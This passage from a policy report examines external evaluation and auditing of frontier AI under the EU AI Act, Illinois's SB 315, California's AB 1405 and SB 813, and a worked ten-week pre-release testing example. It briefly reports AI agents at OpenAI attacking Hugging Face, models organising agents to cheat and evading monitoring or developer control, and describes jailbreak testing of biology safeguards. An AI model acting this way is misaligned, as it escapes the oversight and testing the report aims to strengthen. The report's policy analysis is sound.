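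The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The company can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission has to consider removing the expert only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the point. This right to object is much weaker than OpenAI's right under its November agreements, which in many cases let it approve individual members of an assessor's team.

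If the company refuses access, the Commission has to open proceedings for a fine, because Article 92 doesn't let it enter the company's offices and take the model. The fine could again reach €600 million. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted case file, on terms that bar them from sharing it with the company. The company can also challenge the final decision in the EU's courts.

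This process could take a long time, and a fine wouldn't establish whether the model is dangerous. In urgent cases, the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the company broke the Act and show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The company's refusal would help support the finding. Showing the risk would be harder without having tested the model, though the panel's evidence might be enough.

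Article 93 lets the Commission impose longer-lasting remedies by requiring a company to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can require safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a company that blocks the evaluation may also block that remedy. It can order a model restricted or recalled without meeting that condition, although a court would still expect it to justify so drastic a step. A company that ignored one of these measures would face another fine under the same 3% ceiling.

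The maximum fine is large, but it might not deter a company if a few months' lead over a competitor were worth several billion euros. The threat of losing the European market would probably matter more. The company would also have to explain to customers and investors why it wouldn't let a regulator test its product.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its information powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. It hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed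 that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The Commission's requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company that knows the Act's rules for AI systems. According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a simple request about a system, though they can be fined for a misleading answer. But they must answer a request under Article 91, which covers the underlying models.

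On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could assess models, demand safeguards and in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has shown that it will fine large technology companies in other fields, with penalties against Google in July totalling €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

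The implementing regulation came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers it governs. The scientific panel now has 60 members, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is Lead Scientific Adviser. There is no public sign yet that the panel has issued an alert, or that the Commission has demanded access to a model or appointed experts to test one. The refusal described above is still hypothetical, so nobody knows how quickly the Commission would respond or how strictly the courts would review its decision.

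Finding independent experts may be difficult. The Commission can appoint panel members directly, select people through an open call or use public procurement. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with the company under investigation, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo have relevant experience partly because they work with AI providers. Their agreements with those companies don't automatically disqualify them, but a company facing an unwelcome evaluation would point them out. The Code's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit as aggressively as UK AISI, which would make it less dependent on outsiders.

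Most leading Western developers have signed the Code. The Commission's list, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, and Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Appendix 3.5. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that has not signed must still comply with the Act, and the Commission can evaluate its models in the same way, but the company has not committed to using external evaluators.

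Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable for a developer than proving compliance another way, because the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. But a signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The external evaluator's role is therefore not fully formal, since the developer can end the commitment it depends on. The Commission has the power to evaluate a model whether or not its developer has signed.

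### How far the exceptions leave the developer in control

The exception for similar models is hardest to use for new flagships, where external evaluation matters most, because they will usually score higher than their predecessors. A developer can't honestly call such a model similar unless the gains are too minor to matter. The exception is more worrying for models whose danger comes from how they behave. Quick benchmarks might show that two models are equally good at programming, but not that one is more likely to organise other agents to cheat. The developer only has to consider differences in behaviour that it knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect, so a company that tested less thoroughly might find it easier to claim the exception.

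Small increases in capability could also add up across a series of models. A model that qualifies as similar to its predecessor and completes the rest of the assessment can apparently become the reference for the next one. Because each comparison allows a minor increase, the fifth model might be noticeably more capable than the only one an outsider tested. The Code requires a safety margin in these comparisons, which should limit the problem, but allowing only externally evaluated models to serve as references would prevent it. This rule would exclude some older models that have caused no trouble, though developers could solve that by having one of them externally tested.

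A developer that claims its model is similar to a reference model also doesn't have to give outsiders free access after release to assess the risk in question, or publish a summary of the Model Report. The people most likely to notice a mistaken claim may therefore have only the commercial product to test and no published reasoning to criticise. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped.

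The search exception depends on the conditions the developer offers evaluators. A company could advertise for an evaluator but insist on approving everything they publish, then report that no qualified organisation had applied. The AI Office could reject this, because the Code's provisions are to be read in light of their purpose, and a sham search doesn't help assess risk. A public call leaves evidence of the conditions offered, but other kinds of search can qualify, and rejected evaluators have no stated right to contest the developer's account.

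The developer therefore decides whether a private evaluator takes part before release, though the AI Office can correct that decision later. This check could be powerful, because the Commission can run its own tests whatever the developer claimed. But the AI Office has many companies to supervise, and it often steps in only after the model is on sale. Requiring developers to notify the office of an exception 20 business days before launch would help. The office would then have time to question doubtful claims, without the delays to harmless models that approving every claim could cause.

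Earlier notice would do little about models that a company never releases. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and the commitment to external evaluation normally takes effect then too. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A model like that might never reach the stage at which the Code calls for an outside evaluator, so its developer might never need to claim an exception.

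## Audit laws in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers avoid external evaluation by claiming that a new model resembles an older one, but Illinois has no such exemption for audits. The auditor's job is narrower than an external evaluator's, because it checks whether the company followed the law and its own safety framework and doesn't have to test a model. In September 2026, California adopted two laws that set rules for AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

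### Whom the Illinois law covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to add an audit requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue is therefore exempt from the audit, though it must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

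The Act covers catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage in a single incident as the federal FRONTIER Act. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The list does not include large-scale manipulation, which signatories of the EU Code must consider.

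From 1 January 2028, the Act requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, but it sets no minimum standard for that approach. The subjects include capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use.

### What the auditor does

The audit requirement starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the framework rules. That section also covers transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk submitted to the state, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

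The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted with technical experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists.

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. OpenAI imposed similar conditions on the investigators of the Hugging Face attack but, unlike a company audited under the Illinois Act, it could also decide what to show them.

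"Materials" clearly includes test logs and meeting minutes, but it's less clear whether it includes staff interviews or a model to test. An auditor could argue that it can't tell whether people followed a procedure without talking to them, though the Act doesn't explicitly mention interviews.

The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them and any recommendations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their jobs. It must disclose its methods, the kind of information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

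DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls". In other audits, the term usually means a company's arrangements for making sure people follow its rules, such as requiring a second signature before a payment. AI auditors might differ in how much they demand, from checking that a company has a head of safety to examining whether that person has ever delayed a launch and what happened next.

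The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor hired on 1 January 2028 would also have very little to check, because the duty to follow a framework begins that day. The first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Following one adverse finding

Suppose a company's framework promises that staff won't use a new model extensively until someone has tested whether it can evade the company's monitoring. In autumn 2028, the auditor finds that engineers used a model for six weeks before anyone ran the test, because they were behind schedule.

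The auditor has to decide whether this deviation is material. If so, it describes the deviation in its report to the company and might recommend that the company block access to new models until the test is complete. The auditor has no duty under the Act to alert the state, and the company can impose confidentiality requirements that may prevent the auditor from doing so. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have to refer the most urgent risks to the federal government.

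The company has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The company writes the summary and could put favorable findings first, but it can't materially mislead readers about its compliance. It doesn't have to answer the auditor, adopt the recommendation or explain why it won't.

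The state agency must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the Illinois General Assembly did not require it to review audit reports. The skipped test wouldn't count as an incident unless something else had gone wrong, so the agency could file the audit report without reading it.

A company that breaks its own framework also breaks the Act, so the attorney general could sue. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the Act, so the finding may have no legal consequences if the attorney general has more urgent cases.

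A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for the best-known developers, which earn far more. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of turnover. Bad publicity may therefore worry an Illinois developer more than the penalty, especially if its customers or insurers read the report.

The company must hire an auditor again the following year, but it can choose a different one. The Act doesn't require the new auditor to check whether the company took the previous auditor's advice.

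Employees may also be reluctant to talk to the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, the state agency, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The auditor isn't on this list, so an engineer who told the auditor about the six weeks might have less protection than one who called the attorney general's hotline. Other whistleblower laws still apply and might protect the engineer. But after OpenAI's dismissals in October, many employees would want to be surer of their protection before they spoke.

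### The report the state can't demand

DLA Piper found no provision that gives the state agency, or any other state body, an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The Act lets the agency and the attorney general request access to the report, but only "with redactions". That power adds almost nothing, because the company has to send them the redacted report anyway.

The company makes the redactions itself. It can remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

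In the example, the company might say that the model's name, the dates and the details of the missing test would reveal information about an unreleased product. The attorney general would then learn that the company had departed from its framework, but not that the departure lasted six weeks or what the test was for. The penalty depends on severity, which these details would help establish.

The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports. The Act exempts any that the state holds from freedom of information requests, along with the auditor's working papers. It also requires the company to keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, which would serve little purpose if no official could see it. An attorney general who sued could presumably ask the court to order its disclosure, or might be able to use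 investigative powers under another law. But an official who has seen only the redacted version may not know there is anything to investigate.

The full report could reasonably be kept out of state files, since a state emergency agency may have little experience protecting a developer's secrets. Officials could instead read the report at the company's offices, as the auditor may have to. The EU already goes further, since its AI Office normally receives developers' Model Reports unredacted. Brundage and colleagues recommend that full audit reports go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, but Illinois doesn't require the company to show the report even to its board.

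### Disclosure without an audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. DLA Piper considers both very similar to the Illinois Act, apart from its audit requirement. All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to send risk assessments and incident reports to officials. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit "a significant new obligation" with no equivalent in California or New York.

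Illinois and New York allow penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while California's maximum stays at $1 million. The California and Illinois laws also protect whistleblowers, but New York's doesn't.

A disclosure law mostly relies on the company to reveal its own failures. If engineers used a model for six weeks before testing it, the company's transparency report might accurately describe the tests it ran before the public launch, but readers wouldn't know that one of them was late. Officials would probably find out only from a whistleblower, a leak or an accident. An auditor could find out by comparing the date of the test with the date staff first used the model.

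In Illinois, a large developer's transparency report must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the model. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by reporting that, so disclosure laws like this one don't guarantee that outsiders will take part.

California came close to requiring audits before Illinois did. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The results would have gone to the attorney general. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed, and the committee found in July 2026 that none of California's many attempts to require independent AI audits had yet become law.

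Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork, while DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard, because anyone in the country can read what a company publishes for one state. Audits could fit both descriptions. An audit report published for Illinois would also inform people in California, but California's attorney general couldn't use the Illinois Act to punish a company for what the report revealed.

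### California's registered auditors and verifiers

Two California bills became law on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law, and SB 813 creates a special status for organisations that are good at assessing AI risks.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines the term as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. The 2025 version applied only to audits that a state statute required, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The broader definition would also cover an auditor that a developer hired voluntarily to check its compliance with SB 53.

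Registration is fairly easy. An applicant pays a fee, lists any certifications, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits its standard procedures. The law doesn't require the agency to test applicants, and the public register must include a notice that the state doesn't endorse them. But the agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Before being removed, the auditor gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

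California's AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give its client a report that states what it couldn't assess and describes any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. This is clearer than the Illinois rule, which requires the auditor to describe only its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed. However, AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor or the client to publish the report or send it to the state.

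SB 813 requires the same agency to recognise "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the requirements for applicants and develop procedures for suspending recognised organizations. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The organizations will report every year on their own methods, governance and funding, but not on the companies they assess.

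Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to use a verifier. A developer that does can tell its customers that a state-recognised organisation assessed its model. It may also benefit a little if someone sues it for harm, because the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

For example, suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and injured patients sue the model's developer. The developer could offer the audit as evidence that it had been careful. The patients could reply that the auditor never looked at cyberattacks, or that the developer ignored the auditor's advice. The court would have to weigh both arguments, so a good audit wouldn't be a complete defence.

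Earlier versions of SB 813 gave verifiers much more power. Under the January 2026 version, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would have chosen verifiers to certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. The fiscal note in that analysis also mentions a "rebuttable presumption", a legal assumption that stands until the other side disproves it, though the bill summary lists none. Under the bill as it stood by July, the commission would set two levels of safety standard, one for companies that met the legal minimum and one for those that substantially exceeded it.

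Legislators removed the commission, the certificates and both levels. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven commissioners could understand AI in health care, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet, an industry group, warned that California's definition of advanced safety might conflict with those of other states, since Ohio was considering its own system of verifiers and Connecticut was considering a pilot. These are fair objections to one small body writing standards for all AI, but they apply less to standards for the handful of companies that build frontier models, and the state could have kept those standards.

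### Standards written for accounts

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where it refers to rules on planning an audit, gathering enough evidence and reporting the result. These rules were not written for determining whether an AI model is dangerous.

A financial auditor relies on two sets of standards. Auditing standards cover how to check a company's accounts, such as how to choose a sample of boxes to count in a warehouse. Accounting standards cover what the accounts should say, such as how to value what is in those boxes. An AI auditor can borrow many of the auditing standards but has no real equivalent of the accounting standards.

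If a framework requires a named executive to approve every launch in writing, the auditor can check the signatures and reach a firm conclusion. But if it commits the company to "rigorously test" whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the auditor has no agreed rule for how many experts should take part, how long they should try or what result counts as a failure, so one auditor might accept a multiple-choice test that another would consider useless.

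An auditor could check only the parts of a framework that are easy to verify. Companies would then have a reason to fill their frameworks with signatures and deadlines and make few promises about the quality of their tests.

California's AB 1405 acknowledges more openly that suitable standards may not exist. According to CalMatters' text of the law, auditors must use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The law also lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead of its requirements on independence and report contents, provided the report covers the required subjects. Those rules should make an accountant careful and independent, but they don't set a threshold for how much help with a pathogen is too much for an AI model to give.

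### Four levels of assurance

An audit based on a few documents can reach the same conclusion, in the same words, as one based on months of work inside a company. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
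| AAL-1 | Mainly information from the company | Chiefly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company, more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
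| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | The same range, even if the company is trying to mislead | Not yet feasible |

If a company claims that it monitors all its internal agents, an auditor at AAL-1 might read a description of the monitoring and try it out on one model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and examine the code and logs. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company wasn't running other agents on computers left out of the logs. That is much harder because the auditor would need an independent way to account for all the company's computing power.

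Outside reviews have changed since January. METR's embedded team at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 because it can examine internal systems and question staff, although it doesn't have the same access to model architecture as Anthropic's employees. Most of OpenAI's November agreements are harder to classify. METR gets detailed evidence about one OpenAI training run, which is the kind of deep access AAL-2 calls for, but it doesn't get the view of the whole company that AAL-2 also requires.

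The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. An auditor could stay near AAL-1 by reading documents the company selects, or approach AAL-2 by drawing its own samples from the company's records. Either audit could conclude that the company had "substantially complied". If the Act required auditors to state their level of assurance, readers could tell the two kinds of report apart, and a company that always hired less thorough auditors would have to explain why.

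Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include the assumptions behind it and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Illinois has no such rule, so a company could replace its monitoring system and leave the report approving the old one on its website, with no warning that it is out of date.

### What financial auditors may not do

US rules on the independence of financial auditors became much stricter after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

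| Question | US public companies | Illinois AI audits | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | A board committee of independent directors | The developer | The client |
| Can auditors check their own work? | No, and the law bans many consulting services | No explicit rule | No |
| When can an auditor join the client? | After a year, for certain top jobs, or the firm can't do the next audit | No explicit rule | As soon as the audit ends |
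| Must the lead auditor rotate? | Yes, after five years | No explicit rule | No |
| Who supervises auditors? | The PCAOB | Nobody named | A state agency, or the accountancy board for licensed accountants |

Illinois might get some of the missing rules indirectly, because generally accepted auditing standards include a duty of independence. But a consultancy that helped write a developer's safety framework could argue that the Act doesn't prevent it from auditing that framework a year later, since its past fees are not obviously a "financial interest" in the developer. AB 1405 explicitly prohibits such an audit, and also bars anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months from working on the audit.

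An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the client. The final version bars them from discussing or accepting a job with the client during the audit, but lets them start one the day after it ends. An auditor who hopes for an offer may still be lenient with the client.

Financial auditors also have a way to report problems to the regulator. If an auditor finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and senior managers don't deal with it, the auditor may have to report the failure to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it doesn't, the auditor must send the Commission the report. A similar rule in Illinois would have let the auditor in the example report to a regulator if the company refused to run the missing test.

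A board committee could choose the auditor and approve the fee, so that the managers who missed the test wouldn't be hiring the person who checks on them. This would be an easy improvement, since the companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to have a board committee that hears from outside auditors.

### Whether there is anyone to hire

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources to carry out complex audits. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal liability for misconduct.

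The objection is largely correct today. A bad audit may also be worse than none, because customers and officials might become less cautious after reading it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the letter as evidence that the main obstacle to AI audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how, rather than a lack of interest.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that the profession won't appear until it has customers, since an accounting firm has little reason to train 30 people in frontier AI safety if no developer has to hire them. Illinois gave firms almost 18 months from the day the governor signed the law to the day the audit requirement begins. Anthropic's own proposal for federal regulation, which the committee quotes, would give developers only six months to engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic already works with METR, so it could meet that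 deadline more easily than some of its competitors, but it evidently thinks qualified evaluators can be found.

Financial auditing partly supports this reply. Congress began requiring independent audits for companies that sold shares to the public in the 1930s, but American accountants didn't formally adopt generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. In between, the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have reported millions of dollars of inventory that didn't exist, and its auditors had never physically checked it. The mandate helped build a profession, but investors relied on some poor audits while auditors were still learning.

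AI auditing will also be a much smaller market. Perhaps a dozen companies will need an Illinois audit, so a few good firms could do all the work. But each firm would depend heavily on one or two clients, and would find it harder to criticise a client if losing that client meant closing the practice.

A start date for mandatory audits can create an auditing profession only if people believe the date will hold. The FRONTIER Act would override the Illinois audit with a federal one, and an audit firm might not want to invest until it knows whose rules it will have to follow. Illinois has partly prepared for this, since it can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if that law requires substantially equivalent audits.

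The timing is also awkward because Illinois audits begin a year before California's register opens, on the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria for verifiers. Illinois could avoid some of the delay by adopting California's independence rules now. Illinois's state agency must also publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the Act, but the first is due on 1 January 2029, when there may be very few audits to learn from.

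## A cooperating-body rule worked through for one model release

An auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer kept its promises, but will not help judge whether a new model is safe to release. Under a cooperating-body rule, the developer would still write and sign the safety assessment, but an outside evaluator or public authority with relevant expertise would have a right to test the model, comment on the draft and receive a reply. Researchers have applied ideas from environmental review to AI since at least 2018, mainly to software that makes decisions about people, such as hiring tools and loan systems.

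### What earlier proposals borrowed

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposes a process for public agencies that want to acquire automated decision systems. An agency would review the system before acquiring it, disclose it, take public comments, give people time to challenge it on due-process grounds, and later renew the assessment. The comment period comes from environmental review, where the public can criticise a draft before the agency decides.

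Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, considers what would happen if private companies had to assess their own systems. An assessment should make developers think about harm before they build something, and it should leave a record that policymakers can learn from. He expects companies to undermine the first aim because only they have the necessary information, and they want to make money and avoid lawsuits. Policymakers could learn a lot even if companies cooperated only partly.

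Selbst doubts that public comment suits companies as well as it suits government agencies. The process is slow, and a company that expects competitors to read its assessment will probably write vaguely. Under European data protection law, companies instead work on their assessments with a regulator and needn't publish them, though he warns that secrecy makes regulatory capture more likely. He does want to keep the open-ended questions of environmental review. Canada has its agencies fill in a form of about 60 questions, most of them multiple-choice, and such a form can't reveal a problem its designers didn't think of.

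*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in five fields, including the environment, human rights and privacy. It focuses on the relationship between an "actor", who must explain a project, and a "forum", which can question the explanation and demand changes. In environmental review, the actor might be an energy company and the forum the agency that issues its permit. A developer that approves its own safety assessment is both actor and forum, which the report treats as a failure. The report calls an outside evaluator who can't demand anything a "toothless forum".

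*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) models AI documentation on the environmental impact statement, but notes that officials tended to evaluate effects piecemeal. A safety assessment with separate chapters on biology, cyberattacks and alignment could easily have the same weakness.

Some proposals for frontier models borrow from other fields. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the safety case, which is common in nuclear power and aviation. The developer argues, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. An independent reviewer checks the argument, and a board or regulator then uses it to make a decision. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on nuclear safety, pandemic planning and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under this proposal, developers, cloud companies and public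 bodies would file plans with a public authority for what they would do if certain things went wrong.

A cooperating-body rule can use most of these ideas. It follows environmental review in giving the other body a recognised role while the lead is still writing the document.

### An illustration: a launch in ten weeks

The company, law and test results in this example are imaginary. A developer plans to launch a flagship model in ten weeks. The law covers the companies that Anthropic wanted Congress to regulate. According to Quartz (2026), these train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

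The two cooperating bodies are a small biosecurity non-profit and a government tester with access to classified expertise. A separate regulator approves cooperating bodies and can delay a launch. The tester can't delay a launch, so the developer's engineers have less reason to be guarded with it.

**Week 1 (notice).** The developer tells the regulator what the model is for, when it plans to launch, which severe risks it will assess and whether its own staff already use the model. A lead agency under NEPA announces an impact statement publicly, but this notice stays confidential until launch so that competitors don't learn the developer's plans. As a result, a virologist who doesn't know about the model can't send the developer relevant information the way a local naturalist can tell a lead agency about a rare frog.

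**Week 2: admission.** The government tester joins automatically because the law names it. The regulator chooses the biosecurity evaluator from a list, using published criteria for expertise, security and independence. The US government is less open about how it chooses. Under Executive Order 14409, agencies use an internal process to select "trusted partners" for early access to frontier models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which presents a project on publishing the criteria. When the criteria are unpublished, a rejected organisation can't tell whether it lacked expertise or connections.

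The evaluator discloses that the developer paid the costs of a test the evaluator ran last year. The developer has two days to object to the evaluator in writing, but the regulator decides. The regulator accepts the evaluator because the payment was small and didn't depend on the test's result.

In week 3, the scoping stage, the developer brings an outline of its safety case. The developer concedes that the model may know enough to help someone make a biological weapon, but argues that the safeguards will stop novices from getting that help. The cooperating bodies now know that most of the argument depends on the safeguards. They add an open-ended question about how else the model could contribute to a biological attack.

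As in Mengesha's registry, the developer says in advance how it will respond to a bad result. It will postpone general access if testers get past the biology safeguards in more than 5% of their attempts. This promise would be much harder to make in week 9, when the marketing campaign is already booked.

The tester also wants to train the model further on biology data, to see what a thief could do with stolen weights. The developer thinks theft is a matter for its security team. The rule lets each body study any question within the expertise the regulator admitted it for, so the developer records its objection and the test goes ahead. Without the rule, the argument could take up a week that nobody can spare.

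**Weeks 4 to 7: access.** Both bodies have 20 business days with the model, the period the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example. Each day without access delays the earliest launch date by a day, so the developer gains nothing by providing it late.

The evaluator gets one version of the model that is as close as possible to the product and one without safety training or filters. SecureBio, the non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, requests both in its own pre-release work. It also keeps some test tasks private. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, it may have seen the shared ones in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular tasks.

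In week 6 the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The developer must list the differences, and each body decides which tests to repeat. A large change would extend the access period, which gives the developer a good reason to finish the model before testing begins.

Without safeguards, the new model solves 87 of the evaluator's 100 laboratory tasks, and its predecessor solved 83. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada uses the same two scores to explain why evaluators should report confidence intervals. The 95% interval for a score of 83 runs from 74 to 89, so the difference could easily be chance. The new model does clearly improve on the government tester's classified tasks, which are harder.

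The evaluator then tries 50 reworded requests on the version with safeguards and gets dangerous answers to six of them, or 12%.

**Draft and comments (week 8).** The developer's draft arrives at the end of week 7 and describes the safeguards as reliable. The evaluator replies that 12% is well above the promised 5%. It also criticises the 5% limit itself, because an attacker can keep trying. Even at a 2% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

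In week 9, the developer must give a written answer to each comment and either make a change or explain why not. It improves the filter, and the evaluator then gets through only once in another 50 attempts. The developer refuses to lower the limit because it already suspends accounts after three blocked requests, and at a 2% success rate, a user would get through within three attempts only about 6% of the time.

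This is a reasonable answer, but the evaluator isn't satisfied, because an attacker can open more than one account. Also, with one success in 50 attempts, the 95% interval reaches above 10%, so the developer hasn't shown that the true rate is below 5%.

**Week 10: dissent, referral and decision.** The evaluator writes a one-page dissent, which the developer must publish with the safety assessment on launch day. In it, the evaluator explains that it would change its mind if the interval stayed below 4%, as it would if 10 of 500 attempts got through. The evaluator also publishes its own report, as SecureBio often does, so that readers can see the findings in context. The reworded requests go only to the developer, the tester and the regulator, because they would help an attacker.

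On Monday the evaluator also refers the dispute to the regulator, which has five business days to decide and must publish its reasons. The regulator lets the launch go ahead on time, but only vetted researchers can ask detailed laboratory questions until the evaluator has finished 500 more attempts. Students and some honest scientists lose useful answers for about two weeks.

If the regulator had missed its deadline, the launch would have waited another ten business days and then gone ahead. Khan suggested a similar extension for government tests that run late. The requirement to give reasons restrains the regulator too. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, claimed in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't fix its model to meet them, and can't tell whether officials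 treated a competitor more leniently.

### Rights, duties and safe harbour

| Participant | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes and signs the assessment; objects to an evaluator in writing; redacts trade secrets and dangerous details | Gives ten weeks' notice; provides models and information; answers every comment with reasons |
| Government tester | Takes part in every covered release; has 20 business days of access; refers disputes | Protects what it learns; publishes its conclusion even if the evidence is classified |
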